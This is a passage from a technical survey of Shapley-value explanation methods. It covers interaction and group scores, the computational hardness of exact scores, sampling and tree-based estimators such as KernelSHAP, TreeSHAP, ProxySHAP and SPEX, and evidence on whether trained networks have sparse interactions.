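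A merged score is easy to confuse with an interaction score. Both are averages with the same weights, but the merged score averages the whole contribution of b and c as a pair, while the interaction score averages only the part that exceeds the sum of their separate contributions. The merged pair scores 3, while the Shapley interaction index gives b and c a score of 0. Muschalik and colleagues illustrate the difference with latitude and longitude, which are each informative alone but give an exact location only together.

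### An account of the conflict

The choice of players is especially awkward for text and images, where an analyst might use word fragments, words, pixels or regions. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, try to explain why the scores for a group and for its members disagree. They define the score of a group S as

Σ (|S|/|T|) d(T),

where T runs over the coalitions that contain all of S. A dividend that belongs to five word fragments would thus give two fifths of its amount to a group of two. They prove that the Shapley values of the group's members add up to this score plus a remainder, which comes from coalitions that contain some members of the group but not all. They call the remainder the conflict and argue that one should accept it as a fact about the model instead of trying to remove it.

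The Shapley values of b and c sum to 4. Their group score is −3 + (2/3) × 6 = 1. The remaining 3 comes from b's own dividend, 1, and b's share of its dividend with a, 2.

The decomposition is correct, but it does not explain the effect of merging variables, because the group score of 1 is not the merged player's score of 3. In a model with the single term 6abc, no coalition with a non-zero dividend contains only one of b and c, so by this decomposition there is no conflict. Yet merging b and c reduces their joint score from 4 to 3. In the model b + 4ab, both dividends belong to coalitions that contain b without c, but merging b and c does not change their joint score.

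The decomposition measures how far a model uses a group as a unit. Zheng and colleagues split each member's Shapley value into the part that comes from coalitions containing the whole group and the part that comes from all other coalitions. They then divide the size of the first part by the sum of both sizes. For the group of b and c, the two parts of b's score are 0.5 and 3, so b has a ratio of 1/7. All of c's score comes from coalitions that also contain b, so c has a ratio of 1, which suggests that one should not report c without b.

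They tested the ratio on artificial functions where they knew which variables belonged together. It averaged 0.944 for groups that the functions used only as a unit, 0.471 for those used partly as a unit, and 0.031 for those never used as a unit. They also applied it to language, images and the game of Go, and report that the results agreed with human intuition.

Zheng and colleagues split the model's output into two parts. They describe one part by AND effects, which are dividends, and the other by OR effects, which are present when at least one member of the group is. When a review calls a film boring and disappointing, either word is enough to signal a negative opinion, so one OR effect can replace three dividends. The output can be split in more than one way, and they choose the split that leaves the fewest sizeable effects.

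Every split gives the same Shapley values, but the group score depends on the split. For "x OR y" with both inputs present, the pair scores −1 if we use dividends and 1 if we use a single OR effect. The second score is much easier to interpret, but it depends on a preference for short descriptions as well as on the values of the coalitions.

### Substitution and switching off

A pair's score doesn't determine how the two variables affect each other, as "x OR y" and "x AND NOT y" showed. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) gives two more cases that share a pair score and proposes a way to tell them apart.

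Two independent inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an input is high if it is above 0.5. The first model outputs 1 if at least one input is high, and we explain its output for a record where both are high. The second model outputs 1 only if both inputs are high, and we explain its output for a record where x₁ is high and x₂ is low. The marginal value function gives the following games.

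| Model | None | x₁ | x₂ | Both | Dividend of x₁ | Dividend of x₂ | Dividend of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both high | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| AND, only x₁ high | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

With OR, x₂ makes x₁ unnecessary, while with AND, the low value of x₂ prevents x₁ from having any effect. Someone looking only at the scores that involve x₁ can't distinguish these cases, because x₁ alone scores 0.25 and the pair scores −0.25 in both, and only the score of x₂ alone differs.

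Oh's remedy is to label each variable. The label depends on three effects, each averaged over a sample of comparison records: the effect of the variable alone, its effect when all the others are present, and the effect of all the others without it. These are less exotic than they sound. The effect in context is the leave-one-out score, and the effect of the others is whatever remains of the gap after subtracting it. The labels therefore need only the two obvious scores and the gap. Oh applies the rules in this order:

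| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Inactive | The variable has no relevant effect, either alone or in context |
| Standalone | Its effect is about the same alone and in context |
| Reversed | Its effects alone and in context have opposite signs |
| Amplified | Its effect is larger in context |
| Redundant | Its effect is smaller in context, and the other variables alone reproduce at least half of what it lost |
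| Gated | Its effect is smaller in context, and the other variables do not make up for it |

In the OR case, x₁ alone has an effect of 0.25 but has none once x₂ is included. Because x₂ alone also raises the output by 0.25, x₁ is redundant. In the AND case, x₂ alone lowers the output by 0.25, so x₁ is gated.

Oh tested the labels on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on functions with known logic. Rules that used only the variable's own score and the pair's score never distinguished redundant variables from gated ones. The new labels were right for 74 per cent of the redundant cases and 76 per cent of the gated ones. But the rules behind the new labels did about as well when Oh took the three effects from n-Shapley values, and rules that also used the sign of the partner's score did better overall. So a full set of Shapley scores contains the information that a single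 pair's score lacks.

The labels often differ between entries with nearly the same SHAP value. In four real datasets, Oh compared pairs of entries whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10 per cent. Between 45 and 57 per cent of these pairs had different labels, depending on the dataset. In a model of wine quality, for example, alcohol scored 0.170 for one wine and 0.175 for another, but its effect was standalone for the first and amplified by the rest of the record for the second. These percentages cover only the quarter of entries where the label was not "inactive" and stayed the same in at least 80 per cent of resamples, so they may not hold for less clear cases.

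A model of medical insurance charges better illustrates what a user might gain. Smoking raised the predicted charge mostly by itself. For seven smokers with a body mass index of 30 or more, the other variables in their records increased smoking's effect by about $7,200 on average, while for smokers below 30 they reduced it by about $8,800. Seven people is a small group, but Oh notes that analysts of this dataset commonly include an interaction between obesity and smoking.

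The labels depend on how large an effect must be to count as relevant. Labels on the trained models matched those on the true functions about 95 per cent of the time when the threshold was a tenth of the output's standard deviation, but only 60 to 70 per cent of the time when it was a hundredth. The labels also treat all the other variables as one block. In the three-variable example, c does nothing alone and adds 3 in context, so its label is "amplified", which does not show that c lowers the output by 3 when only b is present. Oh did not test whether the labels help people.

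### Interaction and redundancy across a dataset

Two variables can also be redundant because they carry the same information in the data, even if the model never combines them. Shamail and McWhite (2025), in *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, propose the L-score, which covers this case. They add variables to a model in random orders and record how much each one reduces the mean squared error. For a pair, each order gives a point whose coordinates are the two reductions, and they sort the points into two clouds by which variable came first.

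If the variables are copies of each other, whichever comes first gets credit for the whole reduction. One cloud then lies along the horizontal axis and the other along the vertical axis, forming an L. If the outcome is the product of the two variables, whichever comes second gets all the credit, and the clouds swap axes. The L-score combines each cloud's direction and narrowness. It ranges from −1 for pure synergy, through 0 for independence, to +1 for pure redundancy, so its sign is the opposite of a dividend's.

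Shamail and McWhite compared the L-score with SHAP interaction values on two artificial datasets. In one, the outcome was x₁³x₂ plus noise, and both measures detected the interaction. In the other, the outcome was x₁ and the second variable was x₁³ plus noise. The L-score was strongly positive, while the SHAP interaction values showed no interaction.

I think this difference comes more from the value function than from the L-score. SHAP explains the output of one trained model, and a model that depends only on x₁ has no joint effect. The L-score comes from a game about prediction error, like the regression game of Lipovetsky and Conklin. In that game, ordinary dividends would show redundancy too. If two copies of a variable each remove all the error alone, and remove no more together, the pair's dividend is negative. It is positive when the target is a pure product of two independent variables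 with means of zero.

The L-score adds a fixed scale. Making all the reductions ten times larger doesn't change a cloud's direction or narrowness, so scores from different problems are comparable. For the same reason, a score near −1 or +1 doesn't show that the pair matters much to the prediction.

When the outcome was the product of three variables, every pair had an L-score of about −0.7. Shamail and McWhite take this consistent pattern as a sign of a three-way effect. The dividends would show the effect more directly, because when the variables are independent and have zero means, only the dividend of all three is non-zero. The L-score also cannot identify variables that others switch off, because it averages over a whole dataset and, as Oh points out, this gating is visible only in individual predictions.

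## The cost of computing the scores

All the scores so far came from a complete table of coalition values. The table has eight entries for three variables and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 for twenty. If each entry takes one model run of one millisecond, twenty variables take about 17 minutes, thirty take 12 days and forty take 35 years. The marginal value function needs a run for every comparison record in each entry, so with 100 records, twenty variables take 29 hours.

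### A curve in place of the table

A Shapley value depends on less than the whole table. Give every variable a random arrival time between 0 and 1. The order of arrival is then random, and if a arrives at time q, each other variable is already present with probability q. In the three-variable example, switching a on adds 2 + 4b + 6bc to the output, so a's expected marginal contribution at time q is

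2 + 4q + 6q².

The average of this curve over all times from 0 to 1 is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, the Shapley value of a. The dividend of a coalition of k variables contributes a term in qᵏ⁻¹, whose average is 1/k, so averaging again splits the dividend equally among the k variables.

The curve also contains three other scores for a. It starts at 2 (a's score alone), passes through 5.5 (a's Banzhaf value) at q = 1/2, and ends at 12 (a's leave-one-out score). These three points determine the quadratic, whose average is (2 + 4 × 5.5 + 12)/6 = 6.

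With n variables, the curve is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, so n points determine it. But each point between the two ends is an average over 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions. An exact calculation is practical only if the model's structure makes it possible to compute that average without evaluating every coalition.

### Which models allow an exact calculation

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that when the variables are independent, computing Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. The scores add up to the prediction minus the average, so anyone who has the scores can get the average. Conversely, if each variable keeps its actual value with probability q and otherwise takes a random one, the variables are still independent and only their distributions change. A fast method for computing average outputs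 therefore also gives the points on the curve used to compute the scores.

For a decision tree, the average is fast to compute because it is the sum of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching it. Random forests and boosted trees add up such averages, so their averages are fast to compute too. But Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that the average probability from a logistic regression is #P-hard to compute, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. No known algorithm does that without taking exponential time. The lender can avoid this problem by explaining the log odds, which are linear.

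With the conditional function and correlated variables, Shapley values are hard to compute even for a very simple model. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed this for a model that outputs one of its inputs, using the dataset itself as the distribution. Computing the average output takes one pass through the data, but computing the Shapley values is #P-hard because each coalition has a different set of matching records.

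*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) analyzes each value function separately. It proves that single-baseline and marginal scores can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and tree ensembles used for regression, even for some distributions with dependent variables. Both kinds of score are hard to compute for neural networks and for tree ensembles used as classifiers. The two uses of tree ensembles presumably differ because a regression adds up the trees, while a classifier applies a threshold to the sum or takes a vote, so its output is not additive.

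| Output to explain | Independent variables | Conditional function, dependent variables |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | fast | hard |
| Decision tree or sum of trees | fast | hard |
| Probability from logistic regression | hard | hard |
| Neural network | hard | hard |
| Class chosen by a tree ensemble | hard | hard |

"Hard" here describes the worst case in each class, so a particular network may still be easy.

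*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) cites proofs from game theory, including Deng and Papadimitriou's (1994), that computing Shapley values is #P-hard for many games. It also shows that computing exact scores is #P-hard for models of the form "decline if any of these lists of conditions holds". Under standard assumptions, no fast method can even approximate every score for such models to within a chosen percentage. Both results hold even if no list has more than two conditions. Deciding which of two variables has the higher score is also intractable.

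These results concern relative error, so they don't rule out sampling, which controls absolute error. Keeping relative error within 10 per cent, for example, means estimating a score of one millionth to within one ten-millionth. A lender who can treat a score of one millionth as zero only needs to limit the absolute error.

### Permutation sampling

The most direct estimator puts the variables in a random order, starts from the baseline and switches them on one at a time, running the model after each step. It credits each variable with the resulting change in output, then averages these credits over many random orders. All orders share the same first and last outputs, so m orders of n variables need m(n − 1) + 2 runs. The estimates are unbiased. They also add up to the exact difference between the last output and the first, because the credits in each order do.

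The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders sampled. Across the six possible orders in the example, a's contributions have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the standard error is about 0.45 after 100 orders and 0.045 after 10,000. For c, the standard error after 100 orders is 0.21, which is large compared with its score of 0.5.

The formula for the sampling error does not include the number of variables, so sampling can work for models with many variables. Guaranteeing a precise score can still take many runs. If the output lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, requires about 74,000 orders to put one score within 0.01 of its true value with 95 per cent confidence. For twenty variables, that is 1.4 million runs, more than the complete table needs. Most contributions vary much less than the bound allows for, so far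 fewer orders are enough in practice.

Following each order with its reverse, known as antithetic sampling, can reduce the noise with little extra computation. In the example, the average of a's contributions over two orders has a standard deviation of 3.2 if the orders are unrelated and 1.4 if one is the reverse of the other. Each member of a pair of variables comes after the other in one of the two orders, so the pair's dividend is split equally every time and adds no noise. Only dividends of three or more variables still add noise. For c, whose noise comes mostly from the three-way dividend, the improvement is negligible.

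Another option is to estimate each variable's contribution separately and use more runs for the contributions that vary most. Chen and colleagues point out that, compared with sharing orders among variables, this adaptive sampling needs twice as many runs per contribution, and the scores no longer add up exactly.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP is the form of LIME's regression that Lundberg and Lee adjusted to return Shapley values. Like Faith-Shap with a limit of one variable, it fits the scores to the coalition values by weighted least squares, with their total fixed. The squared error for a coalition of s variables has the weight

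W(s) = (n − 1)/[C(n, s) × s × (n − s)],

which is proportional to the Faith-Shap weight.

To see why the solution is the Shapley value, compare two variables i and j. At the best fit, moving a little credit from j to i must leave the total squared error unchanged to first order. Coalitions with both variables or neither don't notice the move. What remains are coalitions that contain only one of them, and these come in matched pairs, T ∪ {i} and T ∪ {j}. The condition then becomes

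φᵢ − φⱼ = weighted average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}),

where T runs over the coalitions with neither variable and has the weight W(|T| + 1).

Shapley values satisfy the same equation. The value v(T ∪ {i}) appears in the formula for φᵢ with the weight for i joining T, and in the formula for φⱼ with a minus sign and the weight for j joining T ∪ {i}. Subtracting φⱼ from φᵢ adds the two weights. Their sum, |T|!(n − |T| − 2)!/(n − 1)!, is proportional to W(|T| + 1). So the regression scores and the Shapley values have the same pairwise differences. They also have the same total, so they are equal.

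In the example, all six coalitions of one or two variables have equal weight. Replacing b with a raises a coalition's value by 2 − 1 = 1 without c and by 2 − (−2) = 4 with c, an average of 2.5. Replacing c with a raises it by 2 without b and by 9 with b, an average of 5.5. The only scores with these average differences and a total of 10 are 6 for a, 3.5 for b and 0.5 for c.

The exact regression needs the whole table, so KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to their weights and fits the regression to that sample. With twenty variables, about 30 per cent of the draws have exactly one variable present or exactly one absent, although only 40 of the roughly one million coalitions do. Each model run helps to estimate every score. The estimates approach the Shapley values as the sample grows, and Chen and colleagues report negligible bias even for moderate samples.

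The original KernelSHAP estimates marginal scores, but its regression works with any value function. Later versions combine the regression with estimates of the conditional value function.

Chen and colleagues compared the sampling methods on boosted trees, where they could compute the exact scores. KernelSHAP with antithetic sampling was the most accurate with 10 and 79 variables, while the adaptive methods were the most accurate with 280. They suspected that large datasets contain many variables with almost no effect, and that the other methods waste runs on them. When they added 100 irrelevant variables to the smallest dataset, the adaptive methods lost the least accuracy.

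### How TreeSHAP uses the tree

Scores for trees can be computed without sampling. Given one tree, one input and one baseline, the conditions on the path to a leaf determine which variables must be present or absent for the model to reach that leaf. A variable must be present if only the input satisfies its condition, and absent if only the baseline does. A condition that both satisfy makes no difference, and one that neither satisfies rules the leaf out.

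Suppose a leaf with value w needs p variables present and r absent. A variable that must be present earns w if it arrives after the other p − 1 and before all r, so its share is

w × (p − 1)! r!/(p + r)!.

A variable that must be absent removes w if it arrives after all p variables that must be present and before the other r − 1 that must be absent, so its share is −w × p!(r − 1)!/(p + r)!.

Suppose a tree outputs 0 for low utilisation, 1 for high utilisation with a long credit history, and 4 for high utilisation with a short one. The applicant has high utilisation and a short history, and the baseline has low utilisation and a long history. The tree reaches the leaf with output 4 only when both variables are present, so that leaf adds 2 to each variable's score. It reaches the leaf with output 1 only when utilisation is present and history is absent, so that leaf adds 1/2 to utilisation's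 score and −1/2 to history's. The scores are 2.5 for utilisation and 1.5 for history, which add up to 4.

Interventional TreeSHAP computes exact marginal scores by summing over the leaves of every tree and averaging over baselines. Its running time is proportional to the size of the trees and the number of baselines. Chen and colleagues call it "fairly remarkable" because it has neither bias nor sampling noise.

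The older version, path-dependent TreeSHAP, needs no baselines. When it reaches a condition on an absent variable, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training records that went each way. This approximates the conditional function, but Chen and colleagues classify the approximation as biased. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that a small tree can encode any dataset, so computing exact conditional scores for the distribution that a tree describes is #P-hard. The hardness results imply that no one can remove the bias without losing the algorithm's speed.

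### Networks designed for exact scores

Neural networks have no leaves, so their scores can't be computed by summing over leaves as a decision tree's can. DeepSHAP estimates the scores quickly by passing credit backwards through the layers, but its estimates are biased. Another option is to design a network whose Harsanyi dividends are easy to compute.

HarsanyiNet, a design from 2023, does this with units that act as AND gates. Each unit takes input from a few units in the layer below and outputs zero unless all of them are active. Tracing the connections down to the input gives the set of variables a unit depends on. The unit outputs zero if any of these variables is absent, and if all are present it outputs the same value whether or not the other variables are present, so it behaves as a scaled unanimity game.

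The network's output is a weighted sum of its units, so a coalition's dividend is the total weighted output of the units that depend on exactly the variables in that coalition. A single run on the full input gives all the dividends. Splitting each dividend equally among its coalition's variables, then adding up each variable's shares, gives exact Shapley values. However, the analyst has to train this kind of network from the start, with its baseline built in, and cannot use it to explain an existing model.

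Chen and colleagues' ShapNets restrict a network differently, by limiting each unit to about two to four inputs. A ShapNet with one hidden layer gives exact scores but predicts less accurately than other deep networks. Adding layers improves the predictions but biases the scores.

### Fitting a substitute for the game

An analyst with an existing network can instead run it on some coalitions, fit a simpler function to the results, and compute exact scores for that function. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) uses a tensor network, which represents a huge table as a product of many small linked ones. Evaluating a tensor network with every variable partly present takes little computation, so the method can compute n points on each variable's curve and recover the whole polynomial. If the substitute is wrong by at most ε for every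 coalition, each Shapley value is wrong by at most 2ε. The bound doubles with each extra member of a group, to 4ε for pairs and 8ε for triples.

In tests on neural networks with eight to ten inputs, fitting one substitute for 100 similar records took about 250 model runs. A test on a diabetes dataset compared the scores with exact ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. The alternative method was KernelSHAP-IQ, which extends KernelSHAP to groups of inputs.

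| Method | Single variables | Pairs | Triples | Time for single variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor network | 0.994 | 0.637 | 0.143 | 2.8 ms |
| KernelSHAP-IQ, 100 runs | 0.990 | 0.498 | 0.085 | 87.5 ms |
| KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 runs | 0.980 | 0.633 | 0.175 | 635 ms |

The scores for single variables are excellent, and those for triples are close to useless with either method. Heidari and colleagues claim speed-ups of 25 to 1,000 times, but the 2.8-millisecond figure excludes fitting time. Including each record's share of that time raises it to 68.2 milliseconds, only slightly faster than KernelSHAP-IQ with 100 runs. Oddly, KernelSHAP-IQ did worse on single variables with 1,000 runs than with 100, even though 1,000 runs could cover nearly all of the 1,024 coalitions of ten variables. Something other than the number of runs must have limited its accuracy.

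*TN-SHAP-G* adapts the method to graphs such as molecules by linking the small tables in the same pattern as the atoms. Heidari and Rabusseau report a cosine similarity above 0.99 for single nodes with as few as 50 model runs. Fitting is slow, though. Explaining 20 molecules once each took 197.8 seconds in total, compared with 11.6 for GraphSHAP-IQ, a method specific to graph networks. With 50 explanations per molecule, TN-SHAP-G was faster, at 301 seconds against 579. A faster configuration breaks even after about five. Few users would need even that many explanations of one prediction, so the saving in model runs matters mainly when each run takes a lot of compute.

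### Correcting the substitute

Even scores computed exactly from a substitute model contain that model's errors. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) propose a correction in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. Their method, ProxySHAP, fits boosted trees to a sample of coalition values, with one yes-or-no input for the presence of each variable. It computes the trees' scores exactly, using an extension of TreeSHAP to groups of variables. The trees' errors, meaning the differences between the true coalition values and the trees' predictions, form a second game. By additivity, the true scores are the sum of the trees' scores and the scores of this error game. ProxySHAP estimates the error game's scores by sampling, which is less noisy than sampling the original game because the errors are smaller than the original values.

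The correction works well for single variables but can make scores for groups less accurate. Thies and colleagues prove that for groups of k variables out of n, the correction's variance can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹/m, where m is the number of coalitions sampled. With 100 variables, m must be well above 100 for pairs and well above 10,000 for triples to keep this variance small. They recommend the correction mainly for games with fewer than 30 players, or when m is well above nᵏ⁻¹. Without the correction, the scores keep any bias from the trees.

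The tests of ProxySHAP covered 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs. They used *shapiq*, a software package by Muschalik and colleagues that puts many estimators and test games in a common framework. The estimates could be checked by running every coalition in games of up to 25 players, and by using the model's structure in some larger games. ProxySHAP had lower errors than KernelSHAP-IQ and ProxySPEX, which relies on sparse interactions, often by orders of magnitude. It also handled more than 1,000 variables.

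Thies and colleagues report that the advantage of trees persists for neural networks and for artificial games with random dividends. This addresses their concern that trees do well because many of the models being explained are themselves boosted trees. They also explained how CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored 200 image–caption pairs. Each pair had about 60 to 72 players, too many for exact answers, so they judged each explanation by how well it predicted the effect of adding and removing parts. ProxySHAP gave the best results for its running time, but only without the correction, which took about ten times as long and did not help.

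### Choosing an estimator

The choice depends on whether the analyst can choose the model, how many runs are affordable and how much error is acceptable.

| Method | Models it can explain | Model runs | Source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete table | any | 2ⁿ | none |
| Permutation sampling | any | n − 1 per order | chance |
| KernelSHAP | any | one per coalition drawn | chance |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | trees and sums of trees | none, but needs access to the trees | none |
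| HarsanyiNet | only its own design | 1 | none |
| Tensor network | any | about 250 in the tests with 8–10 inputs | poor fit |
| ProxySHAP | any | as many as the analyst allows | poor fit, chance if corrected |

The errors in the table are relative to a fixed game with a single baseline. With the marginal function, using a sample of records instead of the whole population adds further error, even for TreeSHAP.

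A lender with tabular data can usually avoid the trade-off by using boosted trees and explaining their log odds. Each run of an image or language model is slow, so it often makes sense to reduce the number of players first, for example by treating each region or sentence as one player.

Anyone who estimates the scores by sampling should also report how far the estimates have converged. Software can stop automatically once the largest standard error falls below a threshold, but Chen and colleagues warn that the ranking may still be unstable at that point. With standard errors of 0.2, for example, variables with scores of 0.5 and 0.6 could easily change places. Chen and colleagues suggest sampling until more samples are very unlikely to change the order. A lender who must name four principal reasons would only need to settle which variables belong in the top four.

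## Whether trained networks have few large interactions

A game with ten players has 1,023 dividends, and a prompt of 300 words has far more than anyone could list. The dividends would still make a usable explanation if nearly all of them were close to zero. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has argued in more than 20 papers that this is true of trained networks, and that a few dozen sets of variables account for almost the whole output on any one input. The group calls these dividends "interactions", even those of single variables, and regards them as symbolic concepts the network has learned.

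### What holds for every game

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, give two reasons to trust such explanations. One is "universal matching", meaning that the effects reproduce the model's output for every combination of present and absent variables. For dividends this is true by definition. The dividends of a table of 1,024 random coalition values would also reproduce every entry, so universal matching is no evidence about neural networks.

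The other reason is sparsity, meaning that only a few effects are large. This is an empirical claim, and it would be false for a table of random values. A dividend of k variables adds and subtracts 2ᵏ values from the table, so if those values are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the dividend of all ten variables has a standard deviation of 32.

### Counting the large dividends

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, counted large dividends in three language models. They took 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and chose ten words from each as players. They called a dividend large if it was more than 5 per cent of the size of the largest one.

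| Model | Average number of large dividends, out of 1,024 | Average upper bound from their theorem |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 30 | 184 |

The counts varied a lot between sentences, with a standard deviation of 52 for OPT-1.3B, well above the average. The threshold could also be misleading, because 900 dividends, each 4 per cent the size of the largest, would all count as small, although their sizes would add up to 36 times the largest.

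A better test is to discard the small effects and see how well the rest reproduce the outputs. Zhang and colleagues did this for image classifiers, a classifier of 3D shapes, and language models with up to 14 billion parameters, using nine or ten players for each. Like Zheng and colleagues, they used both AND and OR effects, so ten players have 2,048 possible effects. The average number of large effects ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across the models and did not depend much on model size. The 100 largest effects reproduced the outputs on all the masked inputs with an R² of about 0.997.

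This is good evidence that these particular games have short descriptions. The method favours short lists because it minimises the effects' total absolute size, and 2,048 effects can fit 1,024 outputs in many ways. But it generally could not compress a random table, so the result also depends on the networks.

The choice of players is a more serious limitation. For images, Zhang and colleagues divided an early layer of the network into 25 blocks, used the ten with the highest average activation as players, and left the other fifteen in place throughout. For text, they picked meaningful words and phrases by hand. Finding few large interactions among ten selected words doesn't show that there would be few in a whole prompt.

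### A theorem about averages

Ren and colleagues also tried to prove that sparsity should emerge. Let ū(m) be the average output over all coalitions of m variables, minus the output with no variables present. They make three assumptions:

- No group larger than some size M has a non-zero dividend.
- The average ū(m) never falls as m increases.
- Hiding variables does not reduce the average too sharply: ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)ᵖ ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m, for some constant p.

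In the language models, p was around 0.9 to 1.5. If p is 1, hiding half the variables leaves at least half the output on average.

These averages constrain the dividends. Let Aₖ be the sum of the dividends of all groups of k variables. A coalition of m variables contains a fraction C(m, k)/C(n, k) of those groups, so

ū(m) = Σ Aₖ × C(m, k)/C(n, k).

In the three-variable example, the sums are 3 for single variables, 1 for pairs and 6 for the triple. The average output with two variables present is therefore 3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 7/3, which is the mean of the three values in the table, 7, 2 and −2. If the averages grow slowly, the sums Aₖ can't be very large. Ren and colleagues prove that these sums grow roughly like a low power of n, while the number of possible groups grows much faster.

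Bounding the number of large dividends from their sum Aₖ requires knowing how much positive and negative dividends cancel. Let η be |Aₖ| divided by the sum of the dividends' absolute values. In the example, the pair dividends are 4, 0 and −3, so η is 1/7. By the theorem, at most |Aₖ|/(τη) dividends have an absolute value of τ or more.

But |Aₖ|/η is the sum of the absolute sizes, so the last step uses only the fact that if the sizes add up to 7, at most seven of them can be 1 or more, which is true of any list of numbers. The assumptions limit Aₖ but not η. For example, suppose a ten-player game with M at least 5 satisfies all three assumptions and has no dividends for groups of five. If we give half of the 252 groups of five a dividend of +1 and the other half −1, none of the averages changes, so the assumptions still hold, but the game has 252 more large dividends.

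Ren and colleagues treat strong cancellation as a separate case, where they accept that their bound is much weaker. So we have to measure cancellation before we can use the theorem to predict sparsity. Zhang and colleagues measured it for a later version of the theorem, which keeps the second assumption and requires the averages to change smoothly. They found that η, calculated over groups of all sizes, was above 0.1 for 96.6 per cent of inputs to language models and 86.9 per cent of inputs to image classifiers.

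The first two assumptions also seem to matter little in the experiments. Ren and colleagues set M to 9 for games with ten players, which excludes only the dividend of all ten. The averages rose steadily for 85 to 90 per cent of sentences. But the remaining sentences also had few large dividends, between 43 and 80 on average.

### Whether interactions are concepts

*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) acknowledges that there is "still no theory to guarantee" that a group with a large dividend is a meaningful concept, so the evidence has to come from experiments. One natural requirement is that the same interactions recur across inputs of the same kind. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a network that recognises motorbikes from 3D points. The light and front wheel together usually raised the output, while the front wheel and two parts of the frame together usually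 lowered it.

To measure how often interactions recur, Zhang and colleagues listed the 100 most frequent large effects in a category and checked what share of each input's large effects was on the list. The share was 83.0 per cent for 50 photographs of people wearing glasses and 68.7 per cent for 100 motorbikes. With nine players there are about 1,000 possible effects, so a random list of 100 would cover about 10 per cent. However, annotators had labelled the parts so that "left eye" was the same player in every photograph, and the words of two different prompts don't correspond in this way.

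To test whether interactions generalise, Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a dataset and looked for large effects that both copies shared. The shared part made up more than 70 per cent of the total effect for single variables but only 32.75 per cent for groups of six. The effects of large groups were therefore more likely to reflect peculiarities of the training data, which could help someone look for overfitting.

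None of this shows how a network computes its output. Two programs that give the same outputs on all the masked inputs have the same dividends, even if they work differently inside. For instance, one program could compute "x OR y" by returning the larger input, and another by adding the inputs and subtracting their product. The pair of inputs has a dividend of −1 in both programs, although only the second multiplies them. Zhang and colleagues attribute interactions to the whole network, not to particular neurons, and accept that other representations are possible. "Concept" seems too strong a word for a regularity in how the output responds when parts of the input are hidden.

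### Short in one description, long in another

Whether a game is sparse depends on the terms used to describe it. Dividends use AND effects. Two alternatives are OR effects and the Fourier transform, whose terms depend on whether an odd or even number of a group's members are present. The table counts the non-zero terms for three rules with ten inputs.

| Output is 1 when | Dividends | OR effects | Fourier coefficients |
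|---|---|---|---|
| all ten are present | 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| at least one is present | 1,023 | 1 | 1,024 |
| an odd number are present | 1,023 | 1,023 | 2 |

The baseline also matters, as it did for the product of two inputs. For a product of ten inputs, all equal to 1, changing the baseline from 0 to 1/2 turns one non-zero dividend into 1,023 equal ones. Ren and colleagues mention that an earlier paper from the group used sparsity to choose the baseline. That may be a sensible way to get short explanations, but the resulting sparsity is partly due to the choice of baseline.

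### SPEX

The experiments with ten players evaluated every coalition, which is impossible for a prompt of several hundred words. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume sparsity from the start and use it to find the important groups without listing all of them. Most of the team works at Berkeley, and they use the Fourier transform instead of dividends:

v(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|,

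where T runs over all groups of variables. Each coefficient F(T) is an average of all the coalition values, with a minus sign for every coalition that contains an odd number of T's members. In the three-variable example, F(a) is −2.75 and F(a, b) is 1.75. Multiplying F(T) by −2 once for each member of T gives the Banzhaf scores from earlier, 5.5 for a and 7 for the pair.

Kang and colleagues chose this transform because it is less sensitive to noise. Small errors in the model's outputs tend to cancel in a Fourier coefficient, which is an average, but accumulate in a dividend, which is a sum of up to 2ⁿ values. An earlier algorithm that searched for sparse dividends directly failed in practice for this reason. SPEX can convert the large Fourier coefficients it finds into dividends.

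SPEX searches by running the model on a structured set of 256 masks, each hiding some of the inputs. A short calculation sorts all the Fourier coefficients into 256 bins and returns the total of each bin. If only a few coefficients are large, many bins will contain just one large coefficient. To identify the group of variables that coefficient belongs to, SPEX changes the masks by switching a fixed set of variables between present and absent. The bin's total changes sign if the group contains an odd number of the switched variables. Repeating this with different sets reveals the group's members, just as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal. SPEX uses three independent ways of sorting the coefficients, and its default settings suit groups of up to about five variables. With 100 inputs, it needs about 20,000 model runs.

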